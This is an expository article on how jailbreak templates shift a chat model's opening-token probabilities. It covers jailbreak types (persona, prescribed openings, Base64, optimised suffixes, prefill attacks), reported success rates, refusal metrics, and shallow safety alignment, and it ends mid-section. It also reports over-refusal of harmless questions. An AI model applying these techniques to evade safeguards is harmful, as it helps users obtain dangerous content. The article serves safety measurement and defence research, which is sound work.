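# How jailbreak templates change a language model's likely responses

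## Refusal, jailbreak templates and the first tokens of a reply

Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak template is reusable wording placed around such a request to make the model answer it anyway. Some templates are long role-play scripts, and others are a single sentence about how the reply should begin. Users began sharing them on social media soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and developers have been training models to resist them ever since.

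A jailbreak template changes a model's input but not its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. The new input changes the probabilities that the model computes for what comes next, so a few added sentences can undo a refusal.

### From logits to a reply

A language model works on tokens: words, or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, it computes one number for every token in that vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

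p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: "I" and "Sorry", which begin refusals, and "Sure" and "Here", which begin answers. The logits below are invented.

| First token | Logit, plain request | Probability | Logit, with template | Probability |
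|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 69.6% | 2 | 19.7% |
| Sorry | 3 | 25.6% | 1 | 7.2% |
| Sure | 1 | 3.5% | 3 | 53.4% |
| Here | 0 | 1.3% | 2 | 19.7% |

The refusal mass, meaning the total first-token probability on tokens that usually begin a refusal, falls from about 95% to about 27%. Each logit moved by only two points. Because softmax is exponential, that was enough to multiply the odds of "Sure" against "I" by e⁴, or about 55. (In a real vocabulary "I" can also begin a helpful answer, which makes the measurement harder than it looks here.)

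The software that runs the model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing all logits by a number called the temperature. Even without a template, the plain request in the example would get a non-refusing first token 5% of the time at temperature 1 and about 18% of the time at temperature 2. Testing with a single greedy reply can therefore leave a good deal of risk undetected.

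Once the software has picked a token, it appends it to the text and the model runs again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token in a reply depends on all the tokens before it, so the first few tokens have a disproportionate influence on the rest. Safety training acts mostly on these first few tokens.

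### The parts of a chat prompt

The model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, even though a chat window shows separate messages. The chat template, which is unrelated to jailbreak templates, is the fixed set of markers that a system inserts to separate the parts of that sequence. The sequence starts with the system message, in which the developer sets out the model's role and rules. The user's message comes next, followed by the post-instruction tokens, which are the markers that close the user's message and open the model's turn, and then the reply. In a longer conversation, earlier messages and replies sit between the system message and the latest request.

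The post-instruction tokens are the same for every request, and a user typing into an ordinary chat window cannot change them. They are also the last tokens the model processes before it replies, so the distribution over the first reply token comes from the last of these positions. Anything the model has computed about the request can affect that first token only if it is available at this position.

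Some interfaces also let the caller write the start of the reply. This text is called a prefill, and the model continues from it as though it had produced those words itself.

### How training teaches refusal

A model that has only been pretrained to predict text has no settled habit of refusing. Developers usually add one in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example requests with the replies they want, and adjust its weights to make each token of those replies more probable. In preference training, people or other models judge the model's own replies, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the judges are human, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

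Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does both. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives the request and the written safety policy, then produces its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The training example keeps the request but omits the policy, so the trained model has to recall it. In the reinforcement stage, OpenAI's older method rewarded a model based on whether it had correctly refused. For GPT-5, the company instead multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A flatly unsafe reply scores zero, while a partial answer within the policy can score well, so refusal in such a model is less binary than it was in 2023.

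Refusals often begin with the same words, partly because developers asked for them. The scoring rubric in OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) requires a firm refusal to include a short apology and a statement of inability. Supervised training examples also follow a pattern. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) checked a sample of 256 examples from a widely used safety dataset and found that most of the refusals open with a stock refusal before giving a reason. Training on hundreds of such examples repeatedly raises the probability of the same few first tokens.

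Kim and Kim then measured the effect of the stock opening. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two versions of the same safety examples, one with the refusal sentence followed by the reason and one with the reason alone. The model trained with the refusal sentence had a more concentrated first-token distribution, both on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that contained alarming words. It answered 39% of the harmless questions in the XSTest-Safe benchmark, while the reason-only model answered 71%. Average compliance with harmful requests across four jailbreak-style benchmarks was nearly the same, at 21% and 20%. The stock wording therefore seems to cause over-refusal but have little effect on compliance with jailbreaks. However, the reason-only model still declines from its first sentence, so the comparison doesn't show how much refusal depends on the opening tokens themselves.

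The stock phrases also change over time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 model configurations. Of the GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, 72% were identical, consisting of an apology and a statement that it could not assist. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. Llama-3.1-8B never apologised; its stock phrase starts with "I can't". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) detects refusals by searching replies for twelve phrases, among them apologies, "I cannot" and "As an AI". Such lists need checking against each new model, or they will miss refusals that use other words.

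### Types of jailbreak template

Researchers have not settled on one classification of jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-written jailbreaks into seven families, including persuasion and false claims of administrator rights. For a study of the first tokens, it is more useful to classify jailbreaks by how the added text affects the reply, and six types cover most of the experiments.

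*Persona and scenario* templates give the model a character to play, or set the request inside a story, a lesson or a piece of research. A much-tested example is AIM, which *TERM* (2026) describes as an instruction to act as an unfiltered and amoral assistant.

Some templates include instructions about wording. They require the reply to begin a certain way, usually with something agreeable, or ban common refusal phrases. The request itself is stated openly.

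In templates with fixed answer formats, the user asks for the content as an encyclopedia article, program code or structured data. *Objective Matters* (2026) notes that the encyclopedia format often weakens refusal, and *JailBound* (2026) notes a similar effect for code and data formats.

*Encoding and translation* jailbreaks put the request in a cipher, in Base64 (a standard way of writing any data as letters and digits), or in a language that safety training covered little.

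Machine-optimised suffixes are strings of tokens added after a request to make a compliant reply more likely. A program with access to the model's weights searches for them. The best-known method, GCG, tends to produce gibberish, while a later one, AutoDAN, produces readable text.

In a *prefill* attack, the attacker writes the first words of the reply directly, using an interface that allows this. Unlike a prescribed opening, which the model must generate itself and can refuse to produce, a prefill doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

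Real attacks often mix these. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested many such attacks on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They labelled every reply by hand and counted an attack as successful if the reply was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

| Framing | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Persona (AIM) | 75% | 0% |
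| Prescribed opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Several framings combined | 94% | 81% |

Both models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. They still suggest that some jailbreaks depend on the model more than others. The persona that was the most effective single framing on GPT-4 failed every time on Claude v1.3, while Base64 worked about equally well on both.

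### Two explanations from training

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails, and researchers still use them to classify attacks, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

The first is *competing objectives*. A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a template can make these objectives conflict. For example, a template may tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase. This instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. A refusal would be very unlikely to follow that phrase in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer. A ban on refusal phrases acts one step earlier, by lowering the probability of the tokens that would start a refusal.

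If this is right, the content of the instruction should matter, not just its presence. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules against refusal phrases, the success rate fell from 25% to zero. With 32 requests, those are differences of only five and eight cases, so the evidence is no more than suggestive. The hypothesis also implies that making models larger will not solve the problem. The RLHF objective of InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, includes a penalty on KL divergence from the base model (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) and a term for performance on pretraining text. The developer therefore has to trade safety against both, even while training for it.

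The second explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model's tendency to refuse may not extend to all its abilities. The clearest example is Base64, which a large model learns to read during pretraining but which probably doesn't appear in its safety examples.

This predicts that an encoded request will work only on a model able to decode it, as was the case. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave unusable replies to 91% of the Base64 requests and harmful replies to 3%. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 34%, so greater ability made the model less safe here. It also predicts that training against one kind of template will leave a model vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 refused under every role-play template, even when the request inside was harmless, but at least one of the other attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

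*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining framings raised the jailbreak success rate on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% to 71.4%. These figures correspond to one and five of only seven harm categories, and the study did not vary the reinforcement learning itself. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that safety fine-tuning on some categories of unfinished prompt mostly failed to protect against the others. It also suggests that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's pretrained tendency to continue a text coherently. That conflict is a case of competing objectives, so competing objectives and poor generalization can both help explain the same failure.

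Both explanations are also rather easy to apply after the fact. Wei and colleagues classify a request for an answer in an unusual data format as mismatched generalisation and a request for an answer without long words as competing objectives, and it is not obvious why the two should differ. A more serious problem is that both explanations concern training, and neither specifies what happens inside the model when a template succeeds. The model might fail to detect that a disguised request is harmful. Or it might detect the harm and still not refuse, because the template has weakened whatever links detection to refusal, perhaps a direction in the model's internal states that governs refusal. The reply could look the same in both cases, yet a defence that fixes the first problem may not fix the second. Wei and colleagues, who had no access to the models' weights, claimed only "indirect confirmation"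 of their hypotheses and left the study of the models' internals to later work.

This suggests an order of work for countering a template. The first step is to measure how much probability the template moves among the opening tokens, compared with the same request on its own. The next is to find out why those tokens matter so much and where inside the model the refusal fails. A detector can use evidence from either step, and a repair should act on the cause once someone has located it. The last step is to test the repair with attacks aimed at it and with harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the attack tests.

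## Measuring how a template changes the opening tokens

To measure a template's effect, a tester starts with a list of harmful requests that the model refuses. The tester runs each request with and without the template and records the next-token distribution at the last post-instruction token, before the model generates any text.

### Collecting the distributions

Let P_i be the distribution for plain request i, and Q_i the distribution for the same request inside the template. Averaging the plain distributions over all N requests gives a reference refusal distribution:

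p_ref(v) = (1/N) Σ_i P_i(v)

Everything except the jailbreak template has to stay the same, including the system message, the chat template and any earlier turns. The tester should also drop requests that the model answers without the jailbreak template, because there is no refusal to remove. Comparing each Q_i with p_ref measures how far the jailbreak template moves the model from its usual refusal. Comparing Q_i with the matching P_i is stricter, because the model refuses some requests less firmly than others.

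With an open-weight model, the tester can compute the full next-token distribution from the logits. Commercial interfaces provide less information, and *Steering Away from Refusal* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes two substitutes. OpenAI's models have typically returned log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, so the tester assigns a tiny value, or floor, to all the others. If an interface returns no probabilities, the tester can sample the first token many times at temperature 1 and count the results. Counting is imprecise for rare tokens. A token with a true probability of 1% will be missing from a set of 100 draws 37% of the time. Token probabilities can also help attackers, so providers have a reason to restrict them.

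Measurements at temperature 1 understate the risk in a system that samples at a higher temperature. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts. At temperature 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. With ten samples per refused prompt, 14.5% to 38% of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. A tester who has the logits can recompute the distribution at the deployed temperature.

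Measuring reasoning models requires another adjustment, because their first token usually belongs to the reasoning, not the reply. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, inserted an empty reasoning block before reading the first-token probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus. This measures how the model starts its reply without reasoning, and it may refuse different requests when it does reason.

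### Refusal mass

Refusal mass is the simplest measure. If R is the set of tokens that usually begin a refusal,

m(P) = Σ_{v ∈ R} P(v)

R differs from model to model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used only "I" for Llama-3.1-8B, but "I" and "As" for Qwen3-8B, which also opens refusals by describing itself as a language model. Some tokenizers treat "I" and "I'm" as separate tokens, so a list that leaves one out will undercount refusals.

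When the refusal mass m is near 0 or 1, the log-odds ln(m / (1 − m)) is easier to read than m. If m falls from 0.999 to 0.98, a non-refusing first token becomes twenty times as likely, although m has changed by only 0.019. The log-odds drops from 6.9 to 3.9.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the whole distribution, so it doesn't need a list of refusal tokens:

KL(Q ‖ p_ref) = Σ_v Q(v) ln [Q(v) / p_ref(v)]

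With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. The table applies the formula to an invented model with four possible first tokens.

| First token | Reference | With template | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Sorry | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Sure | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.71 |
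| Here | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |

The refusal mass falls from 0.98 to 0.35, and the KL divergence is about 1.96 nats. Nearly all of the divergence comes from "Sure", which is 45 times as probable as in the reference. The drop in the probability of "I" is a large part of what a tester cares about, but its contribution to the KL is small and negative. In this direction, KL mostly measures how much probability the template puts on tokens that rarely begin plain refusals.

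Swapping the two distributions gives KL(p_ref ‖ Q), which is 0.96 nats for the same table. Fu and colleagues put the template's distribution first, while *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) puts the refused prompt's distribution first. Values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much a whole set of distributions differ among themselves. For N distributions with average M,

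JSD = (1/N) Σ_i KL(P_i ‖ M)

The JSD of N distributions cannot exceed ln N, and equals ln N only if no two of the distributions share a token. Dividing by ln N gives a normalised JSD between 0 and 1. For the two columns of the table above, this is 0.39.

JSD is symmetric, and it stays finite even when one distribution gives a token zero probability, because M gives nonzero probability to every token that any of the distributions does. Normalised values are comparable only between sets with the same number of prompts. For example, if half the prompts always produce "I" and the other half always produce "Sure", the JSD is ln 2 however many prompts there are, but the normalised value is 1 for two prompts and only 0.15 for a hundred.

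When the P_i are the distributions for plain harmful requests, M is p_ref, and the unnormalised JSD is their average KL divergence from p_ref. This is a useful baseline for a template's KL because it measures how much plain requests already differ among themselves. A KL no higher than this baseline isn't clear evidence that the template had an effect.

### How uniform refusals are, with and without templates

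Fu and colleagues measured the spread of first-token distributions for harmful and harmless requests on three open-weight models. They converted the normalised JSD to a similarity score:

S = 1 / (1 + normalised JSD)

This score runs only from 0.5 to 1, so 0.52 is close to the lowest possible value and doesn't mean the distributions are half alike. The table gives the scores, with the normalised JSD each one implies in brackets.

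| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.975 (0.03) | 0.566 (0.77) |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 0.914 (0.09) | 0.538 (0.86) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.741 (0.35) | 0.521 (0.92) |

Llama-3-8B begins its replies to harmful requests in almost the same way every time, while its replies to harmless requests vary about as much as the subjects do. *SDialog* (2025) reports a similar contrast on the same model. "I" is by far the most probable first token for harmful requests, while the most probable one for harmless requests, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26. Fu and colleagues attribute the uniformity to safety training, which fits Kim and Kim's results with stock refusal sentences.

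Qwen3-8B is much less uniform, which affects how to read a KL value. Based on the scores, if each set had held 100 requests, plain harmful requests would be about 0.1 nats from their reference on Llama-3-8B and about 1.6 nats on Qwen3-8B. A template with a KL of 1.96 nats would stand out clearly on Llama-3-8B but barely exceed ordinary variation on Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then placed the requests inside 100 jailbreak templates that others had collected from the internet. Similarity rose for both harmful and harmless requests, and for the harmless ones it reached a level comparable to that of refusals. The researchers also counted how many different tokens appeared anywhere in the top 20 across all the requests. The count was in the hundreds on every model without a template, and above 700 on one, but stayed below 100 with a template. Templates therefore narrow the range of openings as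 well as shifting it, so a top-20 list loses less information when a template is present.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about refusal. Fu and colleagues sorted the distributions by whether the request was harmful, not by whether the model refused it, and a model doesn't refuse a harmful request when the template succeeds. They also compared the templated requests with the same requests without any added text. Placing any long passage around a hundred requests makes the prompts more alike, so some of the narrowing might occur with harmless text of the same length.

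### Templates that fix the format of the reply

Suppose a template requires the reply to be a JSON object, which begins with "{". The model might fill that object with harmful instructions, an error message or a polite refusal. The first token will be "{" in all three cases.

If a template puts a probability of 0.99 on "{" and 0.01 on "I", and the reference is the one from the worked example, in which "{" never appears, the formula divides by zero. The tester therefore has to give unseen tokens a probability floor. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ the KL divergence is about 13.6 nats, and with 10⁻⁴ it is about 9.1. Both are several times the value for the template that made "Sure" the most likely opening, and the 4.5-nat gap between them comes entirely from the tester's choice of floor. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a template with a high KL may only lead the model to write something irrelevant.

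Other measures of the same token don't help much. Normalised JSD needs no floor, but it is 0.96 here, close to its maximum. The refusal mass falls to 0.01, which looks like a nearly complete loss of refusal.

Epifantsev and colleagues documented a real case of this kind. From WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, they selected 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in most runs when the answer options were missing. With the options restored but no instruction about format, the probability of "I" as the first token was about 0.5. An instruction to reply with a single letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. A sentence that only introduced the item as multiple choice left "I" at 0.34 to 0.52. The single-letter instruction does get the model to answer instead of refusing, but the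 answer is one letter, and the measurement doesn't show whether the model would explain the same thing in prose.

A tester can reduce these errors by sorting first tokens into three groups instead of two: those that usually begin refusals, those that usually begin answers, and the rest. In the JSON example the shares are 0.01, 0 and 0.99, so the outcome is unknown and the tester has to read further into the reply. The tester can also build the reference from plain harmful requests with the same format instruction attached. The "{" then appears on both sides, and any remaining difference comes from the rest of the template. For top-20 data, a range is more accurate than a floor. The true refusal mass lies between the sum over the visible refusal tokens and that sum plus all the probability missing from the list.

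### How often the first token matches the reply

When a prompt has no jailbreak template, the first token of the reply usually indicates whether the model is refusing, at least on the models researchers have checked. Epifantsev and colleagues collected tens of thousands of replies to open-ended versions of the WMDP questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, "I" began 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of the other replies. On Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" began 94.4% of the refusals and 0.8% of the other replies. They identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which biases the results towards a link between refusals and a first token of "I", and a refusal in unusual words would be counted as an answer.

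Even with those error rates, how reliably a first token of "I" indicates a refusal depends on how often the model refuses. Llama-3.1-8B refused about a tenth of the time, and roughly 87% of its replies that began with "I" were refusals. Qwen3-8B refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 replies, so only about 60% of its replies that began with one of its two tokens were refusals. When a template often succeeds, refusals are rare, and the first token is then least informative.

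Some refusals also have nothing to do with safety. Kainan and Zychlinski compared first-token distributions for several kinds of prompt on small models such as Llama 3.2 3B. Prompts that asked the model to translate or summarise a text, but left the text out, produced distributions close to those for harmful prompts. The model declined because it had no text to work on. A template that garbles the request could raise the refusal mass in the same way.

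Kumar and Ahuja ran the most direct check on jailbreaks while studying why individual attacks succeed. From 10,800 attacks built with 35 methods, they took the cases where the model refused the plain request and an automated judge found that the jailbreak had worked. The refusal and the reply to the jailbreak began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 cases (10.0%) on Llama-3.1-8B and in 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) on Gemma-2-2B. A tester who looked only at the most likely first word would have seen no change in those 184 cases.

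Most methods produced few matches and a handful produced many, so a tester can often predict which methods will make the first-token check fail. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, a persona template has the model write a normal refusal and then a second reply in character, with the harmful content. In another, the template asks for several short pieces of writing under Roman numerals. The reply opens with the numeral "I", which looks the same as the pronoun, and the harmful piece comes second.

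These percentages count only missed successes, because Kumar and Ahuja looked only at jailbreaks that worked. They don't show how often a changed first word means compliance. The JSON example would pass their test and still be misleading. *My Answer is C* (2024), an older paper, also found that first-token scores heavily misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. According to the paper, the scores are especially doubtful where a sensitive topic makes refusal likely.

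### Scoring more than the first token

The usual remedy for the ambiguity of "I" is to score a short phrase y, such as "I cannot". Its probability after the prompt x, written P(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, just as for a whole reply. Suppose a template leaves the first-token distribution unchanged, with "I" at 0.90, but lowers the probability that "cannot" comes next from 0.95 to 0.10. Every first-token measure then shows no effect, although the probability of "I cannot" falls from 0.86 to 0.09.

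*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of such phrases. If the list includes both a phrase and a longer version of it, the sum counts replies that begin with the longer version twice. Very short entries are also ambiguous. For example, the paper's list includes "No,", which can also begin a correct answer to a harmless question.

A sum over phrases also favours short ones, since every extra token multiplies in another number below 1. This causes difficulty in comparisons across languages, because a tokenizer may need two tokens for an apology in English and five for one in Swahili. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore takes the log-probability of each phrase, divides it by the phrase's length in tokens, and keeps the highest value:

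SLL(x) = max_y [ln P(y | x) / |y|]

The normalised score is −0.22 for any phrase whose tokens each have probability 0.8, although the total probability is 0.64 for a two-token phrase and 0.33 for a five-token phrase. The score is good for ranking prompts, but it isn't a probability and reflects only the highest-scoring phrase.

Phrase matching can also miss refusals, and how many it misses may change when the model changes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored Llama-3.2-3B by the probability of "I can't", which opens about 88% of its refusals. That probability averaged 63% on harmful prompts, whereas a judge model found refusals in 74% of the replies to a sample of 100. After fine-tuning on 200 examples, the phrase's probability rose 35 points to 98%, while the refusal rate found by the judge rose 23 points to 97%. Part of the 35-point rise was probably a change of wording,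 so a tester who relied on the phrase alone would have overstated the increase in refusals.

KL divergence extends to several tokens without any list of phrases. For the first n tokens it equals the sum of the KL divergences at each position, averaged over openings drawn from the template's distribution:

KL_n = Σ_{t=1}^{n} E_{y∼Q} [KL(Q(· | y₁…y_{t−1}) ‖ P(· | y₁…y_{t−1}))]

Here Q is the model's distribution with the template and P is its distribution for the plain request. The tester samples some openings with the template in place, feeds each one back after the plain request, and compares the two distributions token by token. Kumar and Ahuja suggest a similar change to their own method, using the first n tokens instead of only the first. This would detect a change where "I" stays and "cannot" disappears, but it would miss a refusal that runs for two sentences before the answer begins,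 unless n were large enough to reach the answer.

First-token scores take little compute, so they are useful for comparing many templates on one model, as long as the replies are ordinary prose and the tester has checked the refusal tokens against that model's real refusals. Scoring several tokens is worth the extra work when the most likely opening is ambiguous, when the prompts are in different languages, or when the comparison is between two versions of a model. The tester has to generate the whole reply and judge its content when a template sets a format, asks for an encoded answer, divides the reply into parts or invites the model to answer twice. Any claim about attack success rate also requires judging whole replies, because the first token contains no harmful content, even when it is very different from a refusal.

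## Why the opening tokens largely decide the rest of the reply

A fall in refusal mass is dangerous only if the rest of the reply depends on how it opens. Let m be the refusal mass, a the chance of a harmful answer after a refusal opening, and b the chance after any other opening. By the chain rule, the overall chance of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Suppose, with invented rates, that a is 0.01 and b is 0.60. The template in the KL example cut the refusal mass m from 0.98 to 0.35, which would raise compliance from about 2% to 39%. If b were only 0.05, compliance would rise from about 1% to under 4%, even though every first-token measurement would be the same. A developer can therefore protect a model by keeping m high or by lowering b towards a.

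A template can change a and b as well as m. The persona templates that produce a normal refusal and then a second, harmful reply work entirely by changing a. To estimate a or b, a tester fixes the opening and has the model write the rest many times. A prefill also fixes the opening, so it can be used for measurement as well as attack. But the prefilled words may be ones the model would almost never produce, in which case the b measured for them is a poor estimate of b for openings that occur in ordinary sampling.

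### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made measurements of this kind in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and proposed an explanation they called shallow safety alignment. They argue that safety training changes a model's distribution mainly over the opening tokens, which is enough to start a refusal, and that the distribution at later positions stays close to the pretrained model's. They tested this on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge.

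Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". To measure the effect of such an opening alone, the researchers began the base models' replies with refusal phrases, since base models have had no safety training. The table gives the share of instructions that got a harmful answer.

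| Start of the reply | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions, without any prefill, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions, so a base model with the right opening is nearly as safe as a chat model. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked, and a base model learns this from ordinary text. In the formula, a is therefore already low before safety training, but how low depends on the refusal phrase. On Llama-2, "I apologize" alone led to seven times as many harmful answers as the longer phrase, presumably because an apology can introduce many things other than a refusal. This is another reason to score a short phrase rather than a single token.

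The table shows that safety training *could* take a shortcut by changing only the opening of a reply. To test whether it does, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each instruction. They fed these answers to the base and chat versions of each model and computed the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position. This measure compares two models on the same text, whereas a template's KL compares one model on two prompts. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. After those tokens, the chat model predicted the next token of a harmful answer much as the base model did.

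That pattern may not be specific to safety. Earlier work by Lin and colleagues, cited in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), found that the differences between aligned and base models shrink in general as the reply gets longer. The prefill experiment by Qi and colleagues is more direct evidence. They placed the first k tokens of each harmful answer at the start of the reply and let the chat models continue. As k grew, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

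"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" traces the influence of the opening tokens to what models see in training. People write the replies for supervised fine-tuning, and they don't naturally write one that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

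The same account explains several attacks in which the attacker writes no part of the reply. Attack suffixes are usually optimised only to make an agreeable opening more probable, and the model supplies the rest. Sampling at a high temperature occasionally produces a non-refusing first token, which may explain the non-refusals that Howard and colleagues obtained. The account also fits harmful fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the model's output distribution changed most over the first few tokens.

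### Prefill on models of 2025 and 2026

Llama-2 and the first Gemma models are old, and developers have had time to respond. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 types of prefill with five versions of each. An attempt succeeded only if two automated judges both rated the reply as harmful and, where the judge gave a graded score, as strongly helpful. A prefill type succeeded on a request if any of its five versions did.

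With so many attempts, a model would give some harmful answers even without a prefill, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without one as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of these requests, so a prefill could raise that figure by at most 17 percentage points. The comparison is more informative for Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models, which refused most consistently.

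The most effective single type of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B (when GPT-OSS answers without reasoning first). On Qwen3-Next Thinking it succeeded on only about 32%. When a request counted as a success if any of the 23 types worked, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. These rates are for an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so they overstate the chance that any one prefill works.

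In most model families, attacks succeeded about equally often at every size, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they succeeded more often against the larger models. Struppek and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on training data and alignment than on the number of parameters.

One of their results complicates the shallow-alignment account. Across six recent models, a generic agreeable opening that could begin almost any reply succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests, while one that also restated the request succeeded on 47.1%. Recent models can evidently recover fairly often from an agreeable first sentence, and they most reliably continue a passage that has already started on the harmful subject. If b were 0.196 instead of 0.60, the template in the example above would raise compliance to about 13%, not 39%. A tester should therefore estimate b on the model being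 tested rather than reuse a figure from 2024.

Automated judges scored every reply in the study, and a manual check found a few errors in both directions. The researchers didn't verify that the harmful answers were correct, since that would need specialists, and their requests called for little reasoning. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can run with whatever opening they like. The results don't cover models that a company serves through its own interface, where it can refuse prefills or filter the output.

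### Why training hardly changes later positions

A training example is usually a complete refusal, which can be long. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama-2 that runs to 325 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model on every one of those tokens, yet the effect shows up mainly in the first few. Lyu and colleagues argue that this happens because the later tokens are already predictable.

They start from a property they call autoregressive consistency, which is a model's tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. The idealised version covers every reply in the safety training data, whether refusal or harmful answer. It assumes that, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. For example, the base model can complete a refusal once it has the opening words "I cannot".

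The next step concerns softmax. Training changes a probability by changing the logits, and the softmax Jacobian records how much each probability p_i moves when a logit z_j moves slightly:

∂p_i/∂z_j = p_i(1 − p_i) if i = j, and −p_i·p_j otherwise

If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, all four entries have size p(1 − p). The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is therefore 2p(1 − p).

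| Probabilities of the two tokens | Norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 |

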